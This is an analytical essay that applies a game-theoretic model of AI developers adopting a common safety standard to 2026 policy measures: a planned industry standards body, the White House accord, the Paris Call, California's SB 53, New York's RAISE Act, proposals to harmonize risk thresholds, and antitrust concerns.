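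| Measure (c = 1 and λ₀ = 0.2 without it) | Long-run threshold, slow learning | Long-run threshold, θ known from the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Starting adoption raised to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Penalty of 0.2 in the first period only | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Permanent penalty of 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Permanent penalty and higher starting adoption | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Raising starting adoption can still save time under slow learning if the standard is risk-dominant and tests are accurate. With θ = 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.01, raising it to 0.6 leads nearly every developer to adopt the standard at once, instead of after about 250 periods.

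### Commitments before evidence

Pooling evidence speeds up learning, which tends to freeze adoption at its current level, so there is reason to get commitments before pooling. Developers that pooled conclusive evidence of θ = 0.6 too early could still recover if 40% of them adopted together, but not by gathering more evidence.

Conclusive evidence has to arrive sooner when θ = 0.4. Suppose three-quarters of developers follow the standard at first and their private tests have a standard deviation of 1. If the evidence arrives in period 1, adopting is worth 1.15 and the standard lasts. If it arrives in period 2, adopting is worth only 0.96, because just 56% of developers followed the standard in period 1, and all of them abandon it. A commitment should therefore bind developers until they have pooled what they know.

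The result of pooling a few noisy tests also depends heavily on chance. Even if five developers each contributed one such test in period 1, there would be a 37% chance that their joint estimate fell below 0.25 and they abandoned the standard.

The calculation is better read as a reason for developers to commit sooner. It does not justify keeping evidence secret until enough of them have committed, because sharing evidence can prevent accidents whatever its effect on the standard.

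### What the current measures change

Most of the measures that developers and governments agreed or proposed in 2026 act on starting adoption, and few change payoffs by much.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They based the plan on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the AI body would have. Without enforcement powers, it could define what counts as adopting and help developers commit together, but it would not change c.

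Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, and that the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first. Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but the standards could cover them later if their models become capable enough.

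SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to have an independent board committee complete a review of its compliance by then. As of 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

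The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". But the standards are internal, so six companies could meet every deadline with six different standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force. Legal force would change developers' payoffs, which slow learners need, rather than just raise initial adoption.

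The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is looser. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

| Company | Planning the standards body | Signed the White House Accord | Signed the Paris Call |
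|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft | no | no | yes |

Amazon and Microsoft attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). No Chinese developer is part of it or the planned body, and *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) suggests that this will not change soon.

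Developers who never adopt a standard make it harder to establish among the rest. If one developer in five will never adopt, a developer at the threshold expects 40% of the industry to follow the standard instead of half, and the threshold under slow learning rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If two in five will never adopt, the threshold rises to 0.7. To offset these increases, a penalty on the remaining developers would have to be 0.1 larger in the first case and 0.2 larger in the second.

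State laws change developers' payoffs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes. Fines of that size hardly lower c, though a violation might cost a developer far more in lawsuits or lost customers.

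California may go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports new proposals there for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Monitors would matter because λ in the model is the share of developers that follow the standard, not the share that have signed it. Suppose 60% sign, but everyone believes that only half of the signatories will comply. Starting adoption is then effectively 0.3. If θ is known to be 0.6, adopting is worth only 0.9 and nobody adopts. Full compliance by the signatories would have led every developer to adopt.

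### Why a common standard needs common content

Developers gain less from one another's safety work if each follows its own version of a standard. Suppose a rival's precautions add only half as much to the value of a developer's own. The payoff from adopting is then θ + λ/2, and the threshold under slow learning rises from 0.5 to 0.75. At θ = 0.6, each developer would still receive a payoff of 1.1 from universal adoption, compared with 1 from existing practice, but slow learning would lead them all back to it.

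The leading developers' policies do differ this much in places. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the capability levels at which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI say they would tighten their safeguards. For cyberattacks, they found the following as of July:

- OpenAI had two thresholds, High and Critical, both defined by what a model can do.
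- Google DeepMind had one, defined by how much additional harm a model would be expected to cause.
- Anthropic had none. An earlier version of its policy had left the question open, and the version of February 2026 dropped the category, although Anthropic still tests for these abilities.

OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so Anterola and colleagues think a common floor is feasible at that level. But a model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no equivalent at the other two companies.

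Developers can also make the same promise but act at different thresholds. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage if it does. They start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If two developers promised to act when a model would add 1% to annual damage, one using the worldwide estimate would act at $5 billion in added damage, and one using the FBI figure would act at $166 million.

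Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a shared way of measuring as well as a common minimum, which any developer could exceed. They could not derive a defensible minimum for biological risks because the evidence is too limited. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a threshold based on how fast AI is improving, which they find fits the wording of all three companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also contribute a little to a common standard, since both define catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

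The companies say in their documents that safety measures work better when rivals adopt them too. This is some evidence that the payoff from adopting rises with λ, but it is weaker than it looks because what benefits society need not benefit the developer. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, refers to the protection of society.

Rules about when to act also do not cover how developers would act together. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares developers' policies with arrangements for nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure. Nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying incidents, and international health rules set time limits for reporting outbreaks. AI developers have clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards, but these deal with one hazard at a time, and a developer cannot tell from them what its rivals would do in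 a crisis.

Mengesha also notes that Anthropic can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. In the developers' game, this is a promise to adopt the standard only while others do. It protects Anthropic from being the only adopter, but one defection could set off others.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and governments would file plans for specified emergencies. Each plan would state the trigger for action, the organisation's response and the resources it would commit. Organisations might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. The filings would bring the initial level of adoption closer to common knowledge, and the bond would lower the payoff from staying, so the registry could help whether learning is fast or slow. It would also let developers disclose their plans without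 first agreeing on how likely each disaster is. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which cooperation collapsed when participants did not know the threshold for catastrophe.

### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree on how to behave risk breaking antitrust law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, ABC News reported.

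Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust action may deter developers from cooperating, even if their fears are not well founded. In the developers' game, this risk reduces the value of joint adoption in particular, because an illegal agreement needs at least two parties. If the expected loss from legal action is 0.2 when everyone adopts and proportionally less when fewer do, the threshold under slow learning rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

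The antitrust risk depends on what developers agree to do. Felstead's main concerns include limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. An agreement to pause development looks much more like a limit on output than an agreement to report incidents does. Felstead favours legal safe harbours and clearer guidance. Most antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

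Legislation avoids much of the problem because a developer that follows a safety law is obeying the government and needs no agreement with its rivals. When learning is slow, a penalty set by law is also what makes a lasting difference, so the legal and strategic arguments both favor legislation. The case for an exemption is stronger if learning is fast, because developers might then need only one joint commitment.

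### Who writes the standard

A standard written by the largest developers could protect them from competition. The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere objected to who writes the rules, not to having rules. Some people in the industry also fear that the planned standards body would shut out developers of open models.

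Exempting small companies, as New York does with its revenue limit, answers part of this objection. Measuring every model by expected harm would not fully answer the rest, because it would not treat all business models alike. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by a factor for how its developer releases it. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, and it can be higher for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. The difference is justified, but Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on release conditions. The companies that plan to run the standards body sell access through their own servers, so they should not choose this factor.

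### When developers settle on a poor standard

Risk dominance depends on what is good for developers, and the cheapest standard may be best for them. Suppose a strict standard has θ = 0.4 and a lax one has θ = 0.6 because its tests cost less. With c = 1, slow learning would establish the lax standard but not the strict one. A penalty on existing practice would not correct this if developers could avoid it by adopting either standard. Lawmakers would have to specify what a standard must contain, which is difficult when the evidence is as thin as it is for biological risks.

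The speed of learning affects how long a poor standard would last. Suppose everyone follows one standard, and another has a θ that is 0.2 higher. Suppose also that developers gain only from rivals that follow the same standard as they do. A developer that switched alone would gain 0.2 from the higher θ but lose 1 from no longer matching its rivals. If the developers knew this from the start, they would never switch. Slow private learning would eventually move them to the better standard, because a developer that expected its rivals to split evenly between the two would prefer it. "Better" here still means better for developers.

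A common minimum makes this trap less likely because a developer that tries stricter practices still meets the minimum and keeps the benefits of a shared standard.
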